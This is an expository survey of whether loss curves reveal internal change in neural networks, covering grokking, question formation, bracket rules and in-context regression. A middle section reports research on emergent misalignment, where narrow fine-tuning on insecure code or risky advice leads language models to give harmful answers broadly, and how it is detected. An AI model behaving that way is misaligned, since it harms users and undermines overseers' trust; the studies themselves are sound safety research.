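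In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on this task. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,830) for training and held out the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its loss on the held-out pairs stayed high. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks, and some grammar tasks show a similar delay.

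### The algorithm the network learned

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it adds numbers by adding angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it turns the input a into the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The embedding, the table of weights that converts each input token into a vector, holds the cosine and sine of this angle. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identity

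cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

with x = w_k·a and y = w_k·b, and its counterpart for the sine. The output weights then give every candidate answer c a logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The constant α_k is the strength of frequency k. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, and every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1.

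For 60 + 70, frequency 14 places 60 at 49/113 of a turn round the circle, because 14 × 60 = 840 is 49 more than a multiple of 113. By the same calculation, 70 lies at 76/113. Together they make 125/113, which is one full turn plus 12/113. The right answer, 17, also lies at 12/113, so the cosine of the angle between it and the sum is 1. The wrong answer 9 lies at 13/113, and its cosine is 0.998. At frequency 35, 9 is almost half a turn from the right answer and its cosine is −0.990. Adding the cosines from the two frequencies gives 17 a score of 2 and 9 a score of 0.008. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies, and adding the cosines from all five gives the right answer a much higher score than any other.

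The evidence for this algorithm is strong. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per key frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Deleting all other frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions through which the output weights receive the key frequencies raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), two-layer networks without attention also solve the task by a majority vote among waves of this kind.

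### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could go back and measure how far the circuit had developed at each point in training. They defined two progress measures, which both start by decomposing the logits for all pairs into waves in a and b.

The restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave except the constant term and the terms for a + b at the five key frequencies. If it is low, the trigonometric circuit can do the sums without the rest of the network. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. If it is high, the network now depends on the circuit even for pairs it had once memorised.

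| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | stays low | falls suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network still answers its training pairs correctly but computes the answers differently. The held-out loss does not yet fall, because the memorised part of the network still interferes with the circuit's answers. This loss falls during cleanup, when the network sheds the memorised part. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, which led Nanda and colleagues to suspect that weight decay was driving both phases.

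### How weight decay swaps one circuit for another

In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, weight decay shrank every weight by one thousandth at each step. Without other updates, a weight would halve in about 700 steps, and the circuit-formation phase lasted 8,000. The training loss therefore stayed flat during this phase only because gradient updates kept rebuilding what the decay removed, though not necessarily in the same form.

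Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give a reason why a network should switch from memorising to generalising. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. Once every training answer is right, the loss rewards larger logits and weight decay penalises larger weights, so an efficient circuit grows at the expense of an inefficient one. Grokking then requires a generalising circuit and a memorising circuit, with the generalising one more efficient but slower to learn. In a simulation that replaced the circuits with two adjustable lookup tables, these conditions produced grokking. The generalising table never took over when they made it less efficient, and the delay before generalisation disappeared when both tables learned at the same speed.

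An invented example shows why the swap can look sudden. Suppose a memorising circuit adds m to the logit of one answer and a generalising circuit adds g to the logit of the right one, with all other logits at zero. On a training pair, both circuits support the right answer. If g grows from 0 to 10 while m shrinks from 10 to 0, that answer's logit stays at 10 and the training loss stays at 0.005. On a held-out pair, the memorising circuit supports a wrong answer. The loss on this pair is 6.0 when g is 2, 2.3 when g is 4, 0.34 when g is 6 and 0.04 when g is 8. Accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% when g passes 5, although both circuits change at a constant rate. Varma and colleagues add that modular addition has no circuits of intermediate efficiency between these two. A richer task with many such circuits should change more gradually.

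Varma and colleagues also tested the account on one-layer transformers. As the training set grew, networks that could only memorise, because their training labels were random, needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that generalised did not. There should therefore be a critical training set size below which memorising is more efficient. As predicted, networks that had learned the whole addition table began failing on held-out pairs again when they were trained further on a small enough subset, and the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. In at least 6 of 200 runs on training sets slightly above the critical size, the network ended with intermediate held-out accuracy, which suggests a mixture of both circuits.

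This is the best-supported explanation of grokking in this setting because it led to correct predictions that could have failed, but it is incomplete. Some networks grok without weight decay, though usually more slowly, and Varma and colleagues can only conjecture that something else in training favours efficient circuits in the same way. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, did not grok without some form of regularisation.

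### Why a flat loss need not mean still weights

In plain gradient descent with a small learning rate and no weight decay, the loss and the weights stop changing together. A step of size η along a gradient of length |g| moves the weights by η|g| and lowers the loss by about η|g|². If the loss is flat, the gradient must be small, so each step barely moves the weights.

Two common features of training can keep the weights changing while the loss is flat. Weight decay moves the weights regardless of the gradient, and the loss can stay level because the gradient step cancels any rise the decay causes. Many optimisers also rescale the gradient. AdamW, which Nanda and colleagues used, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so small gradients can still produce steps of ordinary length.

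In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) shrink the hidden and output weights by a fixed fraction at every update, then move each set a fixed distance in a direction computed from the gradient. For the hidden weights, this direction comes from a "supported-Polar" update, which moves them equally along every direction in which the gradient matrix acts. A tiny gradient therefore moves the weights as far as a large one. They point out that this doesn't guarantee that the loss will be flat or that the movement will be useful.

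Their loss also plateaus clearly above zero, whereas the loss of Nanda and colleagues' network plateaus near zero. Suppose a network chooses among 31 answers and, for every pair, gives the right one a probability of 5% and each of the others about 3.2%. It classifies every pair correctly at a loss of 3.0, not far below the 3.43 of a uniform guess. Once all the training answers are right, the loss measures only confidence, and average confidence can stay steady while the network changes substantially inside.

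Kumar and Sankaranarayanan track those changes with the Fourier fraction. They record each hidden neuron's activation on all p² pairs, where p is the prime, subtract its mean, and average the result over all pairs that have the same sum. The Fourier fraction is the share of the squared activations that remains after this averaging. A neuron that responds only to a + b scores 1, while one that responds only to a scores 0, because every sum occurs once with every value of a and so the activation averages to zero for each sum. The fraction can rise because sum-related activity grows or because other activity shrinks. It also doesn't measure whether the output weights could use the features, so they add a refit, in which they fit new output weights to the hidden activations on the training pairs and test them on held-out pairs. They never put these weights into the network.

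### What the two theorems prove

Both theorems concern a network with one hidden layer that starts from specially constructed weights.

The first result holds for every prime p ≥ 101. The training set consists of the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, just under half of all pairs. The hidden layer must have at least p(p² + 3)/2 units, which is 515,302 for p = 101. With suitable learning rates, there is a set of starting weights from which the network classifies every training pair correctly throughout. Its loss varies by less than 0.45% and stays just below the loss of a uniform guess. Over the same period, held-out accuracy goes from zero to one and the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998.

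In the proof, a core group of units adds correctly from the start and stays essentially fixed. Other units, which harm the answers only on held-out pairs, decay until the core outweighs them. The Fourier fraction rises because a third group of units, unrelated to the sum, also decays. The theorem therefore rigorously models the cleanup phase, but it is not an example of a circuit forming during a plateau.

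The second theorem replaces the special training set with a random one that includes each pair with probability 4/5. For large enough primes p, with probability at least 1 − 2/√p, there are starting weights from which the training loss stays within 5% of a chosen level, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The network answers every training pair correctly throughout. The refit predicts held-out pairs accurately from the first update, but the network does so only at the last update of the window. The Fourier fraction rises at every step, but its total rise is guaranteed only to exceed 1/(24(3p + 1)), or about 0.0001 for a prime near 100. The required width is p²(p − 1)², about 102 million units for p = 101, and the starting features can already represent every function of a and b. The refit therefore improves because it selects a better predictor, not because the network learns features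 that were unavailable before.

These theorems settle whether it is logically possible for training loss to stay flat while held-out accuracy recovers completely under real training updates. They don't show that a network with random starting weights ever enters the regions they describe, so Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use experiments to study that question.

### Experiments from random starting weights

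The main experiment used 20 networks with 512 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 31 with 768 pairs for training and 193 for testing. The settings and the window, updates 4,500 to 12,000, were chosen on earlier development runs and fixed before these 20 began. Inside the window, every training answer stayed correct and the loss, at around 1.5, varied by 6.3% to 7.8%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The refit reached 90% accuracy by update 6,500 in every run, while no network did so before update 9,631. Unlike the first theorem, these results are evidence that features useful for held-out sums can develop while the loss is nearly level.

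The flat loss depends on the training settings, and many networks learn the same task without it. At p = 31, networks with three, four and five hidden layers met a stricter criterion, fixed in advance, in 40, 39 and 38 of 40 runs respectively. With a recipe that was otherwise the same, no run met it when Kumar and Sankaranarayanan changed the prime to 23, doubled the width from 256 to 512, or replaced the supported-Polar step with an ordinary gradient step of fixed length. In the last case the networks still generalised, but the training loss fell at the same time.

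In one-block transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the training loss rose by a median of 33% while held-out accuracy was climbing, and all ten runs met the criterion for these models. This result depended on an added component, a single trained number that multiplies all the logits and slowly shrinks. When that number was held constant, the loss fell as accuracy rose, and none of nine runs met the criterion. No two-block transformer met it either, because the networks began to get training pairs wrong after they had generalised.

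### The objection that the loss is only nearly flat

A loss close to zero can still fall by a large factor. A drop from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ is invisible on an ordinary plot but appears as a long slope on a logarithmic one. The circuit-efficiency account predicts such a drop, because the gradient strengthens the generalising circuit only insofar as this lowers the already small loss. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) suggests that the simplest explanation of grokking is that, once the training loss has reached a certain value, learning the right features is the only way to reduce it further. On this view, the training loss did reflect the circuit's formation, but people plotted it on a linear scale that hid the change.

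This objection is partly right. A logarithmic loss plot is task-agnostic, since anyone can make one without knowing what the network is learning. But a slow decline on that scale is weak evidence of a new mechanism, because the loss also declines when a network that already gives the right answers scales up its logits. The objection is harder to apply to Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers, because their training loss was rising as they generalised, and a rising loss is not a sign of progress on any scale.

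The restricted and excluded losses reveal the circuit by measuring the loss on selected outputs, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only after finding the key frequencies in the finished network. They also describe a version that computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the largest. This version does not require knowing which frequencies matter, but it still assumes that the solution consists of waves. They call their measures specific to small networks on one algorithmic task, and say that larger models seem to require task-independent ones. The Fourier fraction is also task-specific, since its definition contains the rule a + b.

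The refit is closer to task-agnostic because it uses only hidden activations and training labels. Its held-out accuracy rose before that of the one-hidden-layer networks, but in the transformers it reached 50% a median of 1,200 updates after the network did. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan limited it to the eight frequencies with the most energy on the training data, it led the transformers by a median of 700 updates. The version that gave advance notice in a transformer therefore relied on knowledge of the algorithm. Measuring held-out loss requires no such knowledge, but in Nanda and colleagues' network the loss started to fall only once the circuit had formed.

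### The local learning coefficient through grokking

The LLC can change while the training loss is level. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues tracked it through grokking on addition modulo 53 in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026). They used two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units that square their input, estimated the LLC from the training pairs alone, and averaged over 100 random starting points.

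The LLC peaked before the network generalised, then declined while held-out accuracy climbed sharply and training accuracy stayed the same. Cullen and colleagues interpret the decline as a move from a complicated memorising solution to a simpler one. In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner prefers solutions with lower free energy, which for n training examples is roughly n times the loss plus the LLC times log n. Of two solutions with equal loss, it therefore prefers the simpler one, which has the lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this preference does not determine when ordinary training will move from one solution to the other.

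The measurement is more convincing than the accompanying formulas. For a network of this size, the formula for a memorising solution gives an LLC of at most 27,136, and the formula for a generalising solution gives 80,896. Taken at face value, these predict that the LLC should rise as the network moves from memorising to generalising, but in the experiment it fell. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also allow for a lower final value if the network effectively uses fewer hidden units. Their measured final values do grow in proportion to the prime and to the width, as predicted.

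They also compared the LLC with an estimate of the loss's total curvature, summed over all weight directions. The two moved together until the network had generalised, so the LLC added little to this standard measure during grokking in these networks. Afterwards, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the curvature rose.

Other LLC estimates are less clear. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a 2023 hackathon project by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob, was an early version of the experiment. One objection in the discussion of the project is that the LLC curve does not show where generalisation starts, and that the falling training loss could explain the curve's early rise. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks and estimated the LLC before and after grokking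 in the 168 that grokked. He tested whether the change in free energy predicted how long a network took to grok. The relationship had the expected direction, but the fit was poor.

### Verdict for modular addition

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the mean training loss stayed flat for the 8,000 steps during which the circuit formed. The mean held-out loss changed only when the network began to discard what it had memorised.

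Nanda and colleagues report their losses as averages, so the behavior of per-token curves has to be inferred. Per-token losses can't be negative, so if the mean over 3,830 training pairs is 10⁻⁶, no single pair can have a loss above 0.004, and large changes can't be canceling out in the average. Splitting up the average would therefore reveal very little here. Losses are higher in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's experiments, so the losses on individual training pairs could move in opposite directions, and clustering their curves would be a worthwhile test. On held-out pairs, the curves should fall at about the same time because every pair needs the same circuit, so clustering would find little to separate.

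The LLC did detect grokking in Cullen and colleagues' small networks. It peaked before held-out accuracy rose, and computing it required no held-out data. None of the other three signals has a positive result in this case. The result shows that the solution became simpler, but a single number could not show that the network was adding angles. A stronger test would estimate the LLC at the checkpoints of a one-layer transformer and compare the timing of its changes with that of changes in the restricted loss.

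Susceptibilities appear to be untested on grokking. During circuit formation, the model can use both memorised answers and the new circuit on training pairs, but only the new circuit on held-out pairs. Disturbing a component could therefore affect the two groups differently, provided that the probe data include held-out pairs. After cleanup this difference should fade, along with any grouping of tokens that might hint at a mechanism. The heads may be easier to tell apart than the tokens. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads multiply sines and cosines together while the other two mainly amplify the embeddings, so one test is whether susceptibilities separate the heads the same way.

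## Question formation, where two rules give the same loss

In modular addition, the loss on held-out pairs fell once the network had generalised, so the change was visible in a plot of that loss. A transformer that learns to turn statements into questions can switch from one rule to another without any visible change in its loss on new sentences of the kind it trained on. Both rules give the right answer on all those sentences, and they give different answers only on sentence types that researchers keep out of the training questions.

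### Two rules for moving one word

To turn an English statement into a question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it appears.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, illustrate the difference with two sentences. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary belongs to the relative clause "who doesn't sing". The linear rule therefore produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the hierarchical rule produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

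Linguists call a sentence centre-embedded if a clause interrupts the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does here, and right-branching if the extra clause comes at the end. The training questions and the in-distribution test contain only sentences on which the rules agree, while the out-of-distribution test contains only sentences on which they disagree. A network that follows the linear rule therefore scores 100% on the in-distribution test and 0% on the out-of-distribution test, while one that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both. Success on the out-of-distribution test is called structural generalisation, because the network applies a rule about sentence structure to sentence types missing from its training questions.

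### Structural generalisation arrives late and not in every run

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers of 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps each, with ten random seeds. In-distribution accuracy reached its ceiling long before the end of training. Stopping then would have left out-of-distribution accuracy below 40%, but with continued training it rose to nearly 90%. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after the delayed generalisation in modular addition. Unlike in modular addition, the network already answered new in-distribution questions correctly before the change.

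Networks of intermediate depth generalised better than very shallow or very deep ones. An internal measure called tree-structuredness identified the best depth. It scores how closely a computation that combines words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, can approximate the network's own. However, it did not identify the step at which a particular run changed its behaviour. It also relies on the hypothesis that the solution is tree-shaped, so it is closer to a progress measure than to a task-agnostic signal.

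Qin and colleagues trained six-layer networks on the same task from 50 random seeds and found that training was much less orderly. When the training loss levelled off, every run scored 0% out of distribution, so all the networks were following the linear rule. Accuracy then began to rise, but in many runs it swung widely between checkpoints, and in some the swings continued after the learning rate had decayed. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy stayed stable throughout and differed little between seeds.

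They measure these swings by total variation, the average absolute change in out-of-distribution accuracy between checkpoints saved 2,000 steps apart. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6, and one that stays at 100% has zero. The stable runs in these experiments ended at either 100% or 0%, so each model was applying only one rule.

Whether the networks learned the hierarchical rule depended on the half of the training examples that contain no questions. In these examples the network only has to copy a statement, which may be centre-embedded. When Qin and colleagues removed every centre-embedded statement, none of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When they used only centre-embedded statements, the networks strongly favoured it, but replacing as little as 1% of the statements with right-branching ones made this much less likely. When the copied statements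 had fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures, the networks memorised those structures. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50 the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. In-distribution accuracy was 100% whether or not a network had learned the hierarchical rule.

### Why splitting the loss does not help

If a network moves from one rule to the other without changing the probability of any next token in the probe data, every loss curve on those data stays flat. Per-token losses can show changes that the mean hides, but they cannot show this one because no token's loss changes.

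In the question task, the two rules first differ on the opening word of the question. Suppose one network follows the hierarchical rule and another the linear rule, each with 99% confidence. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both networks give "does" a probability of 0.99, a loss of 0.01. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical network still has a loss of 0.01 on "does", but the linear network gives that word a probability of at most 0.01, a loss of at least 4.6. A single sentence of this type in the probe data would reveal the switch, but researchers would know to include one only if they already had a behaviour in mind. No sample of the training questions will contain one, however large it is, whereas a large enough sample will include rare tokens.

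The argument holds only if the two rules give equal probabilities, not just if they favour the same word. If the hierarchical network were 99.9% confident on the shared sentences, its loss there would be 0.001 instead of 0.01. As in modular addition, a logarithmic plot would show that drop but not its cause.

The two rules give the same loss on the questions but not necessarily on the copied statements, because the training loss covers every token in both. In the invented statement "The zebras who the unicorn doesn't amuse do smile", a network can predict "do" rather than "does" only if it keeps track of the plural "zebras" past the singular "unicorn". The loss on such words should fall as the network learns sentence structure. Per-token loss curves on the copied statements might show that learning, but not whether the network also uses the structure to form questions.

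The argument also applies only partly to POLCA, which divides each token's loss change among directions in weight space. POLCA depends on the slope of the loss, which can differ between two networks with the same loss on a token. But the slope shrinks towards zero once a network predicts a token confidently, so POLCA may detect little after the loss has levelled off.

### Grammar that does lower the loss

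Learning sentence structure sometimes shows up in the loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, on books and Wikipedia. The loss fell steeply in every run between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Grammar helps to predict the hidden words in this text, so learning it lowers the training loss.

Two changes happened during the single drop in loss. At its start, some attention heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured this as the share of words whose grammatical parent a simple probe could identify from the attention pattern. That share then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Later in the drop, the model's accuracy improved sharply on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical.

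To test whether the attention pattern mattered, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for attending to grammatical neighbours. The penalised models did not develop the complex grammatical abilities, but they showed an earlier break in the loss, at around 6,000 steps. The researchers interpret this break as a competing strategy that the grammatical one normally holds back. Penalising the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model than ordinary training, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer runs.

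The loss curve in Chen and colleagues' study marked the right stretch of training, but it could not separate the internal change from the improvement in grammar that followed, or show that another strategy was competing with them. They needed a probe and a benchmark, both built with grammar in mind, to distinguish these. In question formation, the loss on the questions does not even mark the right stretch, because the hierarchical rule predicts them no better than the linear rule does.

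### Whether the two rules differ in geometry

The argument from equal probabilities does not apply to the LLC and the susceptibilities, because they also depend on the loss at nearby weights. No one appears to have published an estimate of either signal on question formation, but Wang and Murfet have tried both on a similar problem.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. They built the training data so that two rules fit it perfectly. The Nested rule checks that every bracket closes properly, while the Equal-Count rule checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The rules disagree on strings such as "))((", which has equal counts but is not nested, so the researchers left all such strings out of training and used them as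 the out-of-distribution test. Some networks ended up with one rule and some with the other.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of these networks, treating all of a network's weights as one component. A string's susceptibility then measures how the network's LLC would change if the string became more common in the data. They compared the three networks with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (about 91%) to the three with the lowest (11% or less), and looked for the strings whose susceptibilities differed most between the two groups.

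Two kinds of string that both rules reject had high susceptibilities. In the Nested networks, these were "almost nested" strings, which would be valid without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". In the Equal-Count networks, they were "almost equal" strings, which have two brackets too many of one kind and spend most of their length with more closing than opening brackets, as in ")())()". A plausible reason is that a slightly damaged network makes its mistakes on strings that only just fail the rule it learned, and those strings differ between the rules.

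Wang and Murfet then built two new training sets, each enriched with one kind of string. As they had predicted, the "almost nested" set raised the LLC substantially in the Nested networks and barely changed it in the Equal-Count ones. They also expected the "almost equal" set to raise the LLC of the Equal-Count networks, but the LLC fell in all the networks, and most in the Nested ones. They suggest this prediction failed because the theory describes infinitesimal changes to the data, while theirs were large.

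The choice of rule also shifted when they trained 100 new networks on each set:

| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | Mostly Equal-Count, some Nested |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | Equal-Count in all 100 networks |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | More Nested than with the original data |

The accuracy on the original set means most networks had learned the simpler-looking rule. The change on the other sets fits the Bayesian preference for the solution with the lower LLC when the losses are equal. "Almost nested" strings raise the LLC of the Nested solution, so fewer networks should learn it, and none of them learned it.

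This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a signal computed on training data can separate mechanisms with identical losses on those data. It does not show that the signal can discover those mechanisms, because Wang and Murfet sorted the networks by their accuracy on the held-out strings before comparing them. Without those strings, an analyst would have had 30 networks with somewhat different susceptibilities and no reason to divide them into any particular two groups. A fairer test would cluster the networks by their susceptibilities alone, then check whether the clusters match the rules. The comparison also covers only finished networks, and a change of rule within a single network during training may be harder to detect.

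Internal structure can distinguish the rules without the LLC. Li and colleagues found that networks were more likely to follow the Nested rule on held-out strings if they had at least one attention head whose pattern followed the nesting of the brackets on training strings. They could use such attention statistics to predict which rule a network they had set aside would follow. But someone has to suspect that nesting matters before looking for such heads.

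Measuring a network while it switches between rules is also difficult, because the network could be at a saddle point, where some directions still lower the loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the volume in the LLC's definition does not shrink to zero at such a point. The same work says that researchers currently cannot predict which of two equal-loss solutions gradient descent will select and can only observe the result afterwards.

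### Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Developers can create the same ambiguity when they fine-tune a finished language model, continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. If the dataset contains bad medical advice, the model can fit it by learning to give bad medical advice or by learning to give harmful answers in general. Both would produce much the same text on the training questions. In the second case, the model also behaves harmfully on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code.

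Turner and colleagues then built "model organisms", models that reproduce the effect in a simplified form. For the smallest version, they froze the original weights and trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which adds a pair of vectors. They reported a sharp transition during fine-tuning, in which the adapter's vector rotated and the model moved from aligned to misaligned answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter chat model, and a dataset of risky financial advice.

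They followed the rotation by comparing three checkpoints at a time, spaced five steps apart. They took the changes from the middle checkpoint to the earlier and later ones and calculated the cosine of the angle between those changes. The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, because the two changes point in opposite directions, and +1 if it reverses. A spike therefore marks a turn in the adapter's path, and it can be measured without testing the model's behaviour.

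Rao and colleagues saw such a spike at about step 200 when they first fine-tuned the model on risky advice. They saw no spike when they then fine-tuned it on safe advice or when they returned to risky advice, even though the model's answers became aligned again within the first few steps of safe training. Gradient size, another proposed sign of the transition, showed no clear spike except one at about step 200 that they regard as spurious. They conclude that these internal signs do not consistently track misalignment. Their evidence comes mainly from one model and one dataset, so it is a reason not to treat the signs as general detectors, but it does not refute the original observation.

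One of Rao and colleagues' own results also depended on the data. After safe fine-tuning, the model at first seemed to resist a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

#### What the training loss showed

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell, in a roughly logarithmic relationship, although in some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. The loss would also fall if the model were learning only the narrow task, so a falling loss alone gives no warning of misalignment.

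Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 steps. They tested checkpoints for both the coding skill and broader misalignment to compare when each developed. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint before it had, on average, 93% of the skill that the model would eventually acquire, with a range of 75% to 100%. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, answers to unrelated prompts barely changed until step 8 and then deteriorated sharply.

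They measured the skill with a coding benchmark, not the loss, but the order of events resembles structural grokking because the model does nearly all of its learning on the training task before its behaviour elsewhere changes. But only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned on both random seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters.

#### Which questions exposed the change

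Rao and colleagues found the change by asking the model about things its fine-tuning data did not cover. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless open-ended questions at every 25th checkpoint and had another model grade them. They also tried StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found no strong signal, so testing the model only on obviously dangerous questions would have missed the change.

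The choice of ordinary questions also matters. Betley and colleagues picked their eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them. The models gave misaligned answers to these about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein instead used 240 unfinished sentences on subjects from deception to self-preservation, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts outside the training subjects and found misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases after medical fine-tuning, 34.5% after financial and 27.3% after sports.

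The same work also shows that a loss-based measure can detect the change with the right probe data. The researchers took 50 pairs of fixed answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the model's preference towards the misaligned answer in each pair. This preference is a difference of log-likelihoods, so it comes from the same per-token probabilities as the loss. It shifted towards misalignment in 149 of 150 comparisons across the three models, and in 27 of 30 on ten further pairs. But the answers came from the model with medical fine-tuning, which the researchers already knew was misaligned.

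*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) studies why fine-tuning favours the general solution, and isolates an internal representation of general misalignment that developers could monitor. A narrowly misaligned model and a generally misaligned one would be a good pair for repeating the bracket experiment, using only the fine-tuning data as probe data.

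### Verdict for question formation

Qin and colleagues found that the mean training loss across 50 seeds stayed level while out-of-distribution accuracy rose, fell and settled at different values, so the mean loss did not show the switch between rules. The loss was more informative in emergent misalignment, where it often fell as misalignment grew, but the curve did not distinguish this broad change from ordinary progress on the task.

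Nobody seems to have published per-token loss curves for question formation. On the training questions, such curves could not separate the two rules, apart from slight differences in confidence, because both rules give the same probabilities. On the copied statements, the curves might show the network learning sentence structure. On a held-out sentence, the loss on the first word of the question would clearly show the switch between rules, as the log-likelihoods of misaligned answers did for the fine-tuned models.

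The LLC has not been tested on question formation. In the bracket task, its response to changes in the data depended on the rule the network followed, but one of the two predictions about it failed. Whether the LLC changes when a single network switches rules is unknown.

Susceptibilities are also untested on question formation. The bracket task gives more reason to expect a signal, because susceptibilities there differed between the two rules on strings that both rules classify identically. The unstable runs that Qin and colleagues found offer a good test. In a run that swings between the rules many times while its loss stays level, a researcher could compute susceptibilities on the training questions alone, then use the held-out sentences to check whether they change with the rule.

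## In-context regression, where structure changes late in training

The LLC is untested on question formation, but researchers have measured it throughout training in small transformers that learn linear regression. It fell steeply over a long stretch of training in which the loss barely changed.

In linear regression, an output is a sum of several inputs, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient, plus some noise. The problem is to estimate the coefficients from examples. In the in-context version, the examples are in the network's prompt. Suppose the hidden coefficients are 2 and −1. Ignoring noise, the prompt might pair the inputs (1, 3) with the output −1 and the inputs (2, 1) with the output 3, then end with the inputs (1, 1). The right prediction is 1. Other prompts use other coefficients, so the network needs a procedure for estimating them. Researchers call each set of coefficients a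 task.

The network predicts a number, so its loss is the squared difference between that number and the true output. With noise of a fixed size, this equals a negative log probability up to a constant and a scale factor, so it can be used in place of the per-token loss. The network makes a prediction for every example in the prompt, and the mean loss is the average of the losses on these predictions.

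Hoogland and colleagues trained such a network alongside the small language model whose stages they identified from the LLC. The regression network has two layers of four attention heads each, plus MLP layers, and only 51,717 parameters. Each prompt used new coefficients and contained eight examples with four inputs each. The researchers trained the network for 500,000 steps without weight decay. They estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints and again used the plateaus in the LLC curve as boundaries between stages.

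### A falling LLC and a nearly flat loss

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned to predict about zero for every prompt |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights near the output went to zero |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spread to earlier layers |
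| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | The researchers found no significant change |

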